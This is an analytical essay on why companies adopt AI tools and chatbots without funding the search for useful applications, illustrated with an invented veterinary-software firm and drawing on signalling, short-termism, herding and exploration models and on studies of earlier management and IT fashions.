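# Why executives adopt AI tools without funding the search for uses, and how marketing and visibility incentives shape the choice

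## The decision and the people who take part in it

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have bought AI tools for their employees, told employees to use them and built AI features into the products they sell. By the measure in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), adoption among these large American companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. Many firms adopted the tools before they knew which tasks the tools would improve, and gave nobody the time or money to find out. Researchers in economics, management and software engineering disagree about why. Some suspect that firms do it to impress investors, while others consider it a sensible gamble that employees will learn the tools by using them.

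AI tools are capable, but they are better at some kinds of work than others. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, that public AI models were improving rapidly at skills that matter for AI research and development. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long people take to finish it, and by that measure some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models do less well at open-ended work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on the regular work of their own research group, Epoch AI. The two best met 65% of the standards the group would apply to an employee, and they did better at coding and data analysis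 than at tasks that called for judgment. The same tool can therefore pay for itself many times over in one department and cost more than it saves in another, which makes it puzzling that an executive would pay for the tool but not for finding out where it is worth using.

### An order for a chatbot

Millbrook, an invented example, is a publicly traded company of 400 people that sells appointment and billing software to veterinary clinics. In October, after seeing two competitors show AI assistants at a trade fair, its chief executive tells the product managers that Millbrook's software will have a chatbot by the end of the next quarter. The same month, the company buys every employee a licence for an AI assistant. In November, department heads receive a target of having everyone use the assistant at least once a week. No one has asked the clinics what they would want from a chatbot, and no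 one has a free week to find out which jobs at Millbrook the assistant speeds up.

Millbrook's investors see the company's announcements, its quarterly earnings and its rivals' announcements, but not whether a receptionist in a clinic ever opens the chatbot. They gain when the share price rises, whatever the reason. The Wisconsin School of Business, in an undated article on executives at the largest American companies, reports that Starbucks shares rose 2% on the announcement of an "AI Barista". One price movement proves very little, since shares move every day, but an executive who has heard the story may act on it.

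The board of directors appoints the chief executive and answers to the shareholders. Directors meet a few times a year, and most of what they know comes from what the executives show them and what they read about other firms.

Executives can see budgets, licence counts and usage figures more easily than the benefit. In an April and May 2026 survey of 203 respondents worldwide by the research firm Gartner, 44% of chief executives struggled to show stakeholders a financial return from AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI is key to growth, but CEOs struggle to demonstrate financial returns*). Much of an executive's pay usually depends on the share price or on targets several years out. Such long-term incentives made up 63% of the average finance chief's package (Estrada, 2026, *CFO pay surged 8% last year*). An announcement may lift the share price, but a package that pays out over several years also gives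 executives a reason to want savings that last. Reputation matters too, and the executives in the Wisconsin article felt pressure to move fast but feared that a failed project could ruin a career.

Product managers decide what goes into the software and are responsible for delivering it on time. They see what customers ask for and which features they use, so they are well placed to notice when executives give an order without a purpose. Some of the Microsoft employees quoted in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) wanted the company to tie its push for AI to concrete uses. In *Managing the AI mandate upward*, Indig and Johnson (2026) describe marketing teams that are told to use AI with "no definition of done and no real resourcing". Their newsletter draws on their own work experience, so it shows that such orders exist but not how common they are.

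Front-line workers, the employees who do the work that a tool should help with and who manage nobody, know most about where it helps. Millbrook's support staff could tell the chief executive that most calls come from clinics whose card terminal has lost its connection, which no chatbot can fix. Their performance reviews count calls answered, and nobody asks. Workers also have uses they keep to themselves. Lichtenberg (2025) reported, from a study by the MIT research project NANDA, that employees at more than 90% of companies did daily tasks with personal chatbot accounts, while only 40% of companies had an official subscription. A manager who looks only at the licence count would miss all of that. Some employers try to pay for results: in the first quarter of 2026 the software firm Omnisend gave raises of 2% to 4% to just over half of its 246 employees for using AI to business effect, according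 to Lazzaro (2026), in *Reward or threat?*

The customers, here the clinics, see whether the chatbot answers their questions. They show their judgment mainly by renewing or cancelling a contract, months after the launch and for many reasons at once. AI vendors see how many tokens each client uses. They bill by the token, a unit of text of about four characters in English, so they earn more when use grows, whether or not the client benefits.

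So many people are involved that the decision to order the chatbot may not belong to any one of them. Sugue (2026) reported in *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* that 37% of 775 leaders surveyed by the Conference Board, a business research association, called the ownership of AI-related leadership decisions inconsistent or unclear.

### Buying, requiring and selling

Millbrook made three decisions within two months, and people commonly call every one of them "adopting AI".

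Buying a tool for staff gives them access to it but does little to determine how much they use it. In *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 developers at a large software company, in pairs of teammates who all had free access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Over eight weeks in April and May 2025, the lighter users used it on a median of 5.5 days and the heavier users on 33. The researchers chose pairs with a wide gap in use, so these figures do not describe a typical team, but a difference in access cannot explain the gap.

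A usage mandate is a rule that employees must use an AI tool, often with a numerical minimum. A company can buy a tool without mandating its use, or buy it and later limit its use. Kell (2026) reported in *CIOs and CTOs spent years lauding AI* that by August 2026 technology chiefs who had opened AI tools to their whole staff were capping use as costs rose, and were teaching employees that smaller, cheaper models could often do the job.

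Adding AI to the product changes what customers get, and the benefit is harder to prove. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that a firm can show a payoff from AI most easily when the goal is efficiency, less easily when it is winning or serving customers, and least easily when it is gaining new knowledge. Millbrook can time its support staff with and without the assistant, but to learn whether the chatbot keeps clinics from cancelling, it would have to compare clinics that have the chatbot with similar ones that do not, probably for a year.

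Published adoption rates mostly don't show whether a firm bought AI licences, ordered people to use the tools or changed its product. Castellacci reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found only four that recorded what the firms used it for. He also cites a survey of American firms in which 7% used AI to produce goods or services and 17% used it in any business function.

### What Millbrook could have paid for

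A use case is a specific task or process in which a tool's benefit exceeds its cost. "Customer support" is too broad to be one. Basic chart-making is a small use case at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues dropped it from their test because a model now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the group has partly automated that step.

Castellacci takes a larger example from the World Economic Forum, about the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. In 2025 KPMG used an assistant that the software maker SAP also sells to KPMG's competitors, and applied it to KPMG's own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. Success stories like this deserve some skepticism. The more useful detail is that the work lay in judging which of three million documents were worth giving to the assistant.

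Visible adoption is AI use that outsiders or superiors can see, for example through a product launch, a licence count or a usage figure, whether or not it brings any benefit. A use case can also be visible, as KPMG's was after the Forum published it. Workers' personal accounts may be useful without being visible. Millbrook's chatbot will be visible on the day it launches, but nobody knows yet whether it will be useful.

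An exploration budget is the money, staff time and permission to fail that a firm sets aside to find out where a tool helps. It pays for:

- Staff time. In *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (2026), an organisation hosted AI researchers for a fixed period. They began with employees' complaints about slow tasks, repeated checks and workarounds, covered nine functions of the organisation and ended with a list of use cases in order of priority. Employees need hours of their own as well. "You have to let people try and play," Alicia Lenart, a personnel executive at the software company Atlassian, told The Information. Miller and colleagues describe the alternative: developers under pressure to produce more, who lack the time to learn the skills that would save them time.
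- Trials. The wine app CellarTracker needed six weeks of trial and error before its chatbot would tell users honestly that they were unlikely to enjoy a wine, according to Idaho Business Review's *Business leaders agree AI is the future* (2025). Trials can also need clearance from lawyers and security staff. One of the 15 designers whom Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) brought together for *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, in workshops between May and July 2025, sometimes got approval for a tool in the seventh week of an eight-week project.
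- Measurement. Someone has to record how long a task took, and how often it went wrong, before the tool arrived. Suresh Venkatarayalu, a chief technology officer whose company had 24 generative AI projects in production, told Fortune (2025) that he asks what the use cases are and whether he can measure and track them.
- The right to stop. A manager must be able to report that a trial failed, and close it, without paying for it at the next promotion. If the launch date stands whatever the trial turns up, the trial cannot change anything.

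### Five explanations

There are five competing explanations for why Millbrook's chief executive would pay for a chatbot and 400 licences without funding the search for uses. Economists have built formal models of several of them.

| Explanation | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling: executives adopt AI in order to change what investors, directors or superiors believe about the firm or about themselves. | Spending goes to uses that outsiders can see, and rises before results announcements or a search for funding. | Firms without an outside audience adopt in the same way, and firms with one spend as readily on back-office uses they never mention. |
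| Imitation: executives copy other firms, because they take a rival's choice as a hint that AI pays, or because a mistake that everyone makes is easy to excuse. | A firm adopts soon after its rivals do and picks the same kind of product, although its own work differs from theirs. | Firms choose different tools at different times, according to their own tasks. |
| Budget rules: a manager can get money for a licence with a price and a delivery date, but not for a search with an unknown result. | Managers ask for money to search and finance departments refuse; firms with discretionary funds search more. | Firms with spare cash and loose rules skip the search too. |
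| Sincere belief: executives think AI helps nearly everywhere, so that a search looks like a waste of time. | They use the tools heavily themselves and speak of them in private as they do in public. | They voice doubts in private, or hardly touch the tools. |
| A reasonable bet on learning by use: executives do not know where AI helps, and expect staff and customers to find out more cheaply by using it than a study could. | They give people time, collect what people learn and drop what fails. | They count usage and nothing else, and no project ever ends early. |

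Some of these observations are weak evidence. Firms that adopt in the same month may be copying one another, or they may all be responding to the same new model. Poor early returns do not show that the bet on learning was wrong. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* describes a J-curve, in which productivity falls after adoption before it rises, so a patient executive would expect a disappointing first year. A firm with a generous exploration budget may still find few valuable uses because of what researchers call the mapping problem, the difficulty of discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process.

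### Why the order does not reveal the motive

In the trade fair example, Millbrook's product managers would have received the same order whatever the chief executive's reason for giving it. The chief executive may have wanted something to show investors with the next results, or may simply have followed the two rivals. Perhaps the demonstrations were impressive, or the board would approve a product with a delivery date but refuse an open-ended study. The chief executive may also have expected Millbrook to learn more from clinics' real questions, once the chatbot was live, than from any study.

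Evidence from many firms also leaves executives' motives unclear. *CEOs Will Keep Spending On AI Despite Poor Returns* (Mousicos, 2025) reported in December 2025 on research by the advisory firm Teneo, in which chief executives planned to keep spending although returns were patchy. They might believe in AI, but they might also want to please investors, match a rival or wait out a J-curve, in which returns fall before they rise.

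Asking executives whether they believe in an AI tool does not reveal their motives, because one who is signalling has good reason to say yes. Even Venkatarayalu's sober questions about measurement appeared in a business magazine, where investors could read them. The chief executive may also have both motives, believing in the chatbot and welcoming its effect on the share price.

Employees see the decision up close but can explain it little better. The designers in the workshops had little say over which tools their managers chose. One wondered whether adoption was "just checking a box", and another described leaders who pursued innovation "for innovation's sake". Cha and colleagues left open whether optimism, outside pressure or strategic signalling explained the adoption. Miller and colleagues attribute the habit of deploying tools and leaving staff to figure them out largely to competitive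 pressure, but they interviewed developers, who were not present when executives made the choice.

A change in circumstances can distinguish between the explanations if it affects only one motive. If a buyer took Millbrook off the stock exchange and the company dropped the chatbot's deadline within a month, signalling to investors would look like a likely motive. If the board instead gave the product managers money to spend as they liked, and they spent it on watching receptionists at work, that would point to the old budget rules. Real changes seldom affect only one motive, though, and a buyout usually also brings new managers and a tighter budget.

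## Economic theory of visible adoption and underfunded search

Economists start by assuming that executives have a certain motive, then work out what those executives would do. Most of their models are decades older than ChatGPT, but they explain how a sensible executive can keep choosing the project that loses the firm money.

### Two ways to spend a million dollars

The amounts in this example are invented. Millbrook has $1m to spend on AI. It can launch the chatbot, which investors and rivals will almost certainly notice, for an expected benefit of $0.8m and therefore an expected loss of $0.2m. Or it can test ten possible uses at $0.1m each. Each use has an independent 10% chance of yielding $2m and otherwise yields nothing.

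The search has an expected yield of 10 × 0.1 × $2m = $2m, a net gain of $1m. The chance that all ten tests fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Millbrook has a 39% chance of finding exactly one use, which would leave it $1m ahead, and a 26% chance of finding more.

An owner with shares in many such companies would want them all to search. But if each test had a 5% chance of success, the search would only break even, and below 4% the chatbot would be the better buy. The risk also depends on whether the uses succeed independently. If all ten succeed or fail together, perhaps because Millbrook's records are too messy for any of them, the expected gain is still $1m but the chance of finding nothing rises to 90%.

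### When a launch tells investors something

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can tell good workers from bad before hiring them. In his example, some workers produce 1 and the others produce 2. The employer can see each worker's education but not their productivity. Education does not raise output. Each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers half as much.

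Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least an amount y* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education keeps 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A more productive worker keeps 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. With any requirement between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer finds that the rule identifies them correctly.

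The result depends on education costing the two groups different amounts. If it costs both the same, both make the same choice and the employer learns nothing from it, but everyone may still keep paying for education. For example, half the workers might be productive, and the employer might pay the average, 1.5, to those with the education and 1 to those without. Everyone then studies as long as it costs less than 0.5, because anyone who stopped alone would lose 0.5 in pay.

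A chatbot launch looks more like this second case. A firm that knows where AI helps and a firm that has no idea can buy much the same chatbot from the same vendor at the same price, so investors can't use the launch to tell them apart. If investors mark down companies without AI, both firms launch. Once every company has launched something, investors can't see how a company without a chatbot would have done, so they don't learn whether the markdown was justified. Investors could learn more from a promise to charge clinics only for the questions the chatbot resolves, because that promise would cost a company with a useless chatbot much more than a company with a good one.

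Spence also pointed out that workers need not think of themselves as signalling. They see what employers pay for and respond. Millbrook's chief executive may likewise have noticed only that AI announcements are well received, so the executive's sincere denial of signalling would be weak evidence against it.

### What investors cannot see

Signalling explains why executives launch AI tools better than it explains why they don't fund the search for uses. A model in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) helps explain the underfunding. In it, managers care about both the current share price and the firm's long-run earnings.

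A firm's earnings in Stein's model have a lasting part and a passing part, and nobody can observe the two separately. Investors see the total and use it to forecast later years. Managers can raise this year's figure by skipping investments that would have paid off later, and investors cannot see them do it. Every extra dollar gained this way costs the firm more next year than the one before, because managers give up the weakest investments first. They stop at the point where

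cost next year of the last dollar gained = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r).

Here r is the return that investors require, π is the fraction of their shares that the managers will sell at today's price, and α is how much investors raise their forecast of future earnings for each extra dollar earned today. If π is zero, the cost is 1 + r and the managers invest as much as they should. With invented values of 10% for r, 10% for π and 0.2 for α, the cost is about $1.47, so the managers turn down every hidden investment that returns less than 47%, although the shareholders require only 10%.

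Investors know that managers pad earnings, so they subtract the usual amount from what managers report. A manager who stopped padding would face the same deduction and look worse than the others, so managers keep padding even though it misleads no one.

This problem affects only investments that investors can't see. They can see a new factory, but when a company assigns more people to look after its clients, which is Stein's example, the accounts show only higher operating costs. Most of an exploration budget is hidden in the same way because it pays for staff hours.

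Bebchuk and Stole (1994), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment*, show that managers who care about the short-term share price invest too little when investors cannot see how much a firm invests, and too much when investors can see the amount but not how productive it is. This result fits the puzzle more closely than any other in this literature, because the search for AI uses resembles the first case and the chatbot resembles the second.

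Brandenburger and Polak (1996) showed that managers concerned about the share price can make the choice the market favours even when their own, better information supports a different one. This can happen even when many well-informed firms face a similar decision. Investors also shift their emphasis between growth and profit margins. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied how these shifts interact with firms' strategies, which might help explain why some companies open AI tools to everyone one year and cap their use the next.

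Stein's own evidence is one suggestive case. By the end of 1984 the chip maker Analog Devices had put over $28m into more than a dozen young technology firms, whose losses did not appear in its income statement. A 1985 change in accounting rules required Analog to include them. Its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7m in 1984 to $4.5m in 1986, and recovered only to $6.1m in 1987. But Analog's own research spending, which also reduces profit, kept growing, so the evidence is mixed. *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2023) provides broader evidence that firms with long-term projects invest more when investors' long-term information improves.

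The economist Michael Jensen argued the opposite, that pressure from shareholders keeps managers from wasting money. Share prices tend to rise when firms announce more investment, and he inferred from this that managers have no reason to hold back. Stein replied that if managers approve only projects that clear an excessively high bar, each announcement is very good news, so the price rises even though they invest too little. By that reasoning, a jump in Millbrook's share price would not be evidence about the projects it had turned down.

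### Copying a rival

Millbrook's chief executive gave the order after seeing two competitors' AI assistants. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may copy others and ignore their own information, which is rational for them but wasteful for society.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest in the same kind of project. Each manager is either able or not, and neither knows which. Able managers receive useful information about the project, and the others receive noise. Outsiders later see who invested and whether the project was good, and the managers care only about how outsiders then judge their ability. The model also assumes that able managers tend to make the same mistakes because they receive the same information.

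An example with invented numbers shows how the last assumption works. Half of all managers are able. Able managers judge a project correctly 80% of the time and always agree with one another, while the rest are right half the time. Good and bad projects are equally common, and outsiders take every decision as an honest judgment. If the second manager invests alone and the project fails, outsiders put the chance that this manager is able at 13%. If the first manager invested too, they put it at 46%, because the same signs could have misled two able people. If the first manager has invested and the second privately thinks the project is bad, the second can expect outsiders to put that chance at 56% on average after copying and 33% after refusing. Outsiders who understand this incentive to copy will learn nothing from the second manager's decision.

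Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that shared mistakes are not essential to herding. They had seemed essential only because Scharfstein and Stein studied a special case in which a manager's information, taken alone, reveals nothing about the manager's ability. That case requires one exact value for the probability that a project is good. If the probability in the example is instead 60%, and able managers err independently, the second manager's doubts cancel out the first one's confidence and the probability stays at 60%. Investing is still more likely to turn out right, and it gives the second manager an expected reputation of 48%, against 42% for refusing. If a good project earns $1m and a bad one loses $2m, the second manager's decision to invest gives the firm an expected loss of $0.2m, the same as on Millbrook's chatbot.

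In this corrected version, outsiders put the chance that a failed executive is able at 29%, whether the executive failed alone or with others. Failing with others therefore protects an executive's reputation only if executives tend to make the same mistakes. That is plausible with AI, since they watch the same demonstrations and read the same forecasts.

People can also imitate others in good faith, because they think the others know something. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes one form of this, an information cascade. Each person has a private hint about an investment and can see what earlier people chose. Once those who invested outnumber those who declined by two, the next person should invest regardless of their own hint, and so should everyone after that. Later decisions add no new information, so a hundred adopters may be no better informed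 than the first two. If each hint is right 55% of the time, the crowd has about a 43% chance of being wrong, hardly better than the 45% chance for a person deciding alone.

A cascade rests on so little information that a small piece of news can break it. An executive who copied rivals to learn from them should therefore want to know how their chatbots are doing, and should drop the idea if they are doing badly, while one who copied them for safety has reason to wait until they drop it first. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that these motives can seldom be told apart using records of who invested and when. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) connect herding with the investment booms that have followed new technologies and ended in severe downturns.

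### Why search loses out inside a firm

A private company with no rivals might neglect search too. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploitation, the use and refinement of what an organisation already knows, from exploration, the search for something new. The returns from exploration are less certain, come later and turn up further from the people who did the work. If Millbrook's head of support frees one agent for a week to try things out, calls go unanswered that week, while any benefit may go to the product team next year.

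Success makes the imbalance worse, because the better people become at a method, the more they gain from using it again and the less attractive an unfamiliar alternative looks. A firm can become so good at an inferior method that it never tries a better one properly, even if nobody there is vain or afraid.

March also simulated a firm of 50 people who held beliefs about 30 facts, with some of the beliefs wrong. People gradually adopted the firm's official doctrine, and the doctrine absorbed the beliefs of those who were right more often than it was. Over 80 runs, the firm learned the most when the doctrine changed quickly and people conformed slowly. Fast conformity removed the dissenters the firm could have learned from. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation, found that free experimentation helps an organisation greatly but should not go to excess.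 At Millbrook, requiring everyone to use one assistant in one approved way could eliminate the unusual private habits that include the good uses.

March's argument explains why executives don't fund the search but not why they adopt the chatbot, which is also new and uncertain. His analysis of competition comes closer to explaining both. When many firms compete to be first, a wide spread of possible results becomes more valuable than a good average, but that spread is a danger to a firm that mainly wants to avoid coming last. An executive who wants to lead the market in veterinary software therefore has a reason to search where nobody else is looking, while one who is afraid of falling behind has a reason to ship what the others ship.

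### One year or three

The choice between the two projects depends on when somebody judges the executive and what that person looks at. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbot earns $0.4m in each of its first two years. The search takes the first year, and each use it finds earns $1m in each of the next two years.

| How the board judges the executive | Chatbot | Search | Likely choice |
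|---|---|---|---|
| After one year, by whether there is something to show | Almost certain | 65% at best | Chatbot |
| After one year, by money earned less money spent | −$0.6m | −$1.0m expected | Chatbot |
| After one year, by how many uses the firm has tested and decided on | One at most | Ten | Search |
| After three years, by money earned less money spent | −$0.2m expected | +$1.0m expected | Search |
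| After three years, by losses, except those that rivals also made | Little blame | 35% chance of blame | Chatbot, for a cautious executive |

A board can therefore make the search for uses attractive to executives without lengthening the evaluation period, by asking after one year what the company has tested and learned. A longer period is also not enough on its own, because executives can still choose the chatbot if the board waits three years but excuses only the failures of fashionable projects.

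The private reward for visibility need not be large to favour the chatbot. An executive who receives 1% of the three-year result gives up $12,000 by choosing the chatbot over the search, because the two projects differ by $1.2m. The executive still comes out ahead if the launch is worth more than $12,000 in reputation or job prospects. If the board gave a newly found use as much recognition as a launch, the search would bring that recognition 65% of the time, and the launch would have to be worth more than about $34,000 to the executive to favour the chatbot. Many executives have pay tied to results several years out, which favours the search, but only to the extent that one project can change those results.

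Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the effect of pay in a laboratory. Subjects ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district, but the best strategy was to move to the school and change nearly everything else, including the recipe and the price. The share of subjects who ended in the best location was 40% among those who received half the profits from all the rounds, 60% among those on a fixed wage, and 80% among those who received half the profits from only the last ten rounds. Adding a threat to this last scheme, that the game would end early if profits in the first ten rounds were poor, reduced the share to 45%. A payment to those whose game ended early raised it to 65%. The sessions lasted about an hour and paid $24 on average, so nobody's career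 was at stake, but the direction of the effect fits the table in that people search less when they lose something by failing early.

### The case for adopting first

Launching the chatbot may still be a good decision, although so far it has looked like a mistake that somebody has a private reason to make. Clinics might ask the chatbot for something nobody had thought of, so the launch would be an option, a small payment now for the right to make a better-informed choice later.

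Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, gives the simplest version. A worker has two periods and two methods. The old method succeeds with a known probability p. The new one has a lower expected probability, x, but if it succeeds once, the worker's estimate rises to s, which is above p. The worker tries the new method first and returns to the old one if it fails. This plan beats using the old method twice if

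x ≥ p / (1 + s − p).

If p is 50% and s is 75%, the new method is worth trying even when its expected chance of success is only 40%. The worker accepts worse odds in the first period because the result improves the choice in the second. Manso adds that the experiment is more valuable when there are more periods, and when more colleagues can use what one of them discovers. This is the best argument for buying 400 licences before anyone knows what they are for, because one receptionist's trick can spread to the whole company, and waiting for a study would lose months of such discoveries.

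The advantage of experimenting comes entirely from the worker's freedom to go back to the old method after seeing the result. If the worker had to use the new method in both periods, or never found out whether the first attempt had worked, the new method would be worth trying only if x were at least 50%.

The same holds for the chatbot. The launch itself is expected to lose $0.2m. Suppose there is a 20% chance that clinics' questions point to a follow-up product worth $2m, and an 80% chance that the follow-up would lose $1m. If Millbrook records the questions and builds the follow-up only when they support it, then

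value = −$0.2m + 0.2 × $2m = +$0.2m.

If nobody keeps the questions, Millbrook has to decide whether to build the follow-up without the information in them. Building it would lose $0.4m on average, so the company does better not to build it, and the launch is worth −$0.2m, as before. If the follow-up is already on the roadmap and no one can cancel it, the launch and follow-up together are worth −$0.6m. Whether the launch is worthwhile therefore depends on what the company does afterwards.

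### Records and the right to stop

This lets outsiders tell whether an executive is betting on learning or only wants others to see the adoption. They can ask whether anybody recorded results that could have changed the decision, and whether anybody had the power to stop the adoption. Executives who are betting on learning need both, whereas those who only want visibility can do without them and may prefer to have no record of a failure.

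The record has to measure benefits rather than count weekly users, because employees can raise that count without getting anything useful done, for instance by opening the assistant every Friday and otherwise working as before. Letting people explore is not enough either. In the lemonade experiment, subjects on a fixed wage explored a great deal, but only 55% of them kept careful track of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those who earned a share of the later profits.

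Spence's argument applies to the test itself. Any company can produce a dashboard, so having one doesn't distinguish companies that want information from those that want publicity. Closing a project that the chief executive has announced in public is harder to fake, because it embarrasses someone who wanted publicity but is useful to someone who wanted information. The closure has to follow from the recorded result, since a company can also cancel its chatbot in a general round of cost cuts without learning anything about chatbots.

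A company can fail the test even if its executive did not adopt AI for show. A sincere believer may see no need for records, and budget rules may prevent a manager from paying for them. Failing the test therefore rules out a well-run bet but does not distinguish between the other explanations. An executive whose company passes may still have wanted publicity. A decision to stop may also become outdated, because a use that failed may work a few months later as AI tools improve. This is another reason to keep records, which let the company repeat the same trial with a newer model.

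Millbrook's chief executive could have settled much of this in October by writing a single page. It would have stated which calls the chatbot should handle instead of the support staff, how many of those calls there were at the time, and the number at which the company would switch the chatbot off in June.

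## Studies of earlier management and technology fashions

Millbrook's chief executive has a private reason to prefer the chatbot only if launching it brings a personal reward. Theory can't settle whether executives receive such rewards, but researchers can look for them in the records of earlier fashions. Large companies have adopted quality programmes, self-managing teams and several generations of business software since the 1980s, and it is now possible to see what happened to the companies and their leaders.

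### How a management idea becomes a fashion

Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, defined a management fashion as a short-lived shared belief that some technique is at the forefront of management progress. Shareholders, directors and employees expect managers to use efficient methods and to keep improving them. They often can't tell whether a manager is doing so, so they judge the manager by whether he or she uses techniques that are currently well regarded. Older techniques stop looking like progress, so managers always need new ones.

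Consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools meet that need. Abrahamson likens them to publishers and record companies, which pick a few works out of many, edit them for the market and promote them. They notice or invent a technique, then argue that companies have a dangerous weakness and that the technique is the best way to cure it. Good research sometimes supports the argument, but at other times the evidence is little more than that a successful company uses the technique. Scholars sometimes follow the popular management press, as academic writing on corporate culture did in one study that Abrahamson cites.

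His list does not include software vendors. A quality circle, a regular meeting in which workers look for ways to improve the product, needs little software. AI vendors can do everything a consultant does to create demand, and they also sell the tool.

By one estimate, 90% of the 500 largest American companies adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982. The number of articles about them began to fall after 1983 and was back at its old level by 1986. A later survey found that more than 80% of the large companies that adopted quality circles had dropped them by 1987.

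Managers also adopt fashions in response to real problems, and Abrahamson argued against dismissing them as gullible. Quality circles, for example, spread when American companies were losing ground to Japanese competitors and had good reason to worry about product quality. Vanity and a real problem can both motivate the same adopter. The danger is that managers will respond to a real problem with whatever remedy is popular.

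Abrahamson also expected fashions to trickle down from prestigious companies, which adopt a technique to stand out and move on to something new once others copy them. A late imitator may therefore adopt a technique just as the leaders lose interest in it. This is a prediction, as is most of the article, which sets out nine propositions for other researchers to test.

### Adopting in name

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 how an organisation can follow a fashion without changing much. Outsiders withdraw support from an organisation that does not appear to use the methods they believe in, but those methods may suit its work badly. The organisation can avoid this conflict by officially adopting the methods while leaving daily work unchanged, which is called decoupling. For example, a manufacturer might appoint a vice-president for quality and hold a training day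 without changing how it runs the production line.

*What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) describes an earlier investigation that gives a rough idea of how often companies appeared to adopt a management programme without seriously practising it. George Easton and Sherry Jarrell wanted a list of companies that practised total quality management, a company-wide effort to find and remove the causes of defects. They searched annual reports, job titles and award records, and approached 207 companies that seemed to have such a programme. Fourteen declined to take part. Of the other 193, 17 turned out to have no programme, and Easton and Jarrell rejected 53 more after interviews showed that the effort was inadequate. So 36% of the companies that appeared to practise total quality management did not seriously do so. The true share may have been higher, since the interviews were with senior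 managers, usually the head of quality, and not with front-line workers. Some of the 53 may have fallen short because the programme was hard to carry out.

### Reputation and pay without better results

Staw and Epstein then asked what companies gained from quality programmes, work teams and "empowerment" (giving employees more say in decisions). They studied 100 of the largest American industrial companies in the first half of the 1990s and measured each one's connection with these techniques in three ways. They counted the articles that mentioned the company together with one of the techniques, adjusting for company size. They calculated those articles' share of the company's total press coverage. They also checked whether the company was on Easton and Jarrell's final list, which included 36 of the 100.

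None of the three measures predicted better financial results. Companies whose 1994 coverage focused more on the techniques had lower returns in 1995, but Staw and Epstein found no effect in either direction over three to five years. The 36 companies with serious quality programmes did no better than the rest. The techniques may still have been useful. American product quality improved in these years, and when most companies improve together, comparing them won't show the improvement. A gain in a single factory may also not show up in company-wide returns.

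Companies that the press linked to the techniques did gain in reputation. *Fortune* magazine asks executives, directors and financial analysts every year to rate the companies in industries they know. The linked companies rose in these ratings, even after Staw and Epstein allowed for their size, profits and earlier reputation. In the three-year comparison, an increase of one standard deviation in such coverage was associated with a gain of 0.16 points, where the average company scored 6.7. The same increase in financial performance was associated with a gain of 0.14 points. The raters considered the linked companies more innovative and better managed but not financially sounder, and their finances were in fact no sounder.

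Chief executives' salaries and bonuses also rose with the coverage, but better financial performance had no detectable effect on either. The techniques made no difference to long-term pay, so a fashionable AI launch might raise only an executive's salary and bonus, which are the smaller part of the package.

Staw and Epstein also partly separated talk from action. Press coverage and a serious quality programme each predicted a better reputation when the other was held constant. Companies that adopted a programme in name only could therefore expect some of the credit, though less than companies that carried one out.

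### The same pattern in business software

*The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) offers a closer comparison to AI than quality programmes do, because it covers technologies, whereas a quality programme is mostly meetings and training. Wang followed 109 large American companies from 1994 to 2003, using their press coverage and their budgets for eight innovations that were fashionable at some point, including e-commerce, customer relationship management and groupware (software for working together).

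When the press mentioned a company 1% more often alongside a rising technology, the company's reputation score was about 0.5% higher the next year, and its chief executive's salary and bonus were about 0.3% higher. The gain in reputation held even for companies that had not invested in the technology. The mentions were not linked to later financial performance.

Companies that did invest gained reputation too, and every $1m they spent was associated with about $45,000 more in pay for the chief executive the following year, regardless of how the company performed. A raise of that size would more than make up for the $12,000 that choosing the chatbot over the search cost an executive with a 1% share of the results in the Millbrook example. However, the companies Wang studied were among the largest in the country, and a raise that is small there would be conspicuous at a firm of 400 people.

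The estimates can't hold far beyond the typical case, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Wang reports a gain of 0.66 reputation points on a ten-point scale for each $1m invested. At that rate, $10m would raise a company's score by 6.6 points, and any large company could afford to become the most admired in America.

Companies that adopted a technology after its press coverage had peaked gained no reputation for doing so. This may help explain why executives skip the search for uses. The search takes time, and by the time it produces an answer, adopting the technology may no longer win approval.

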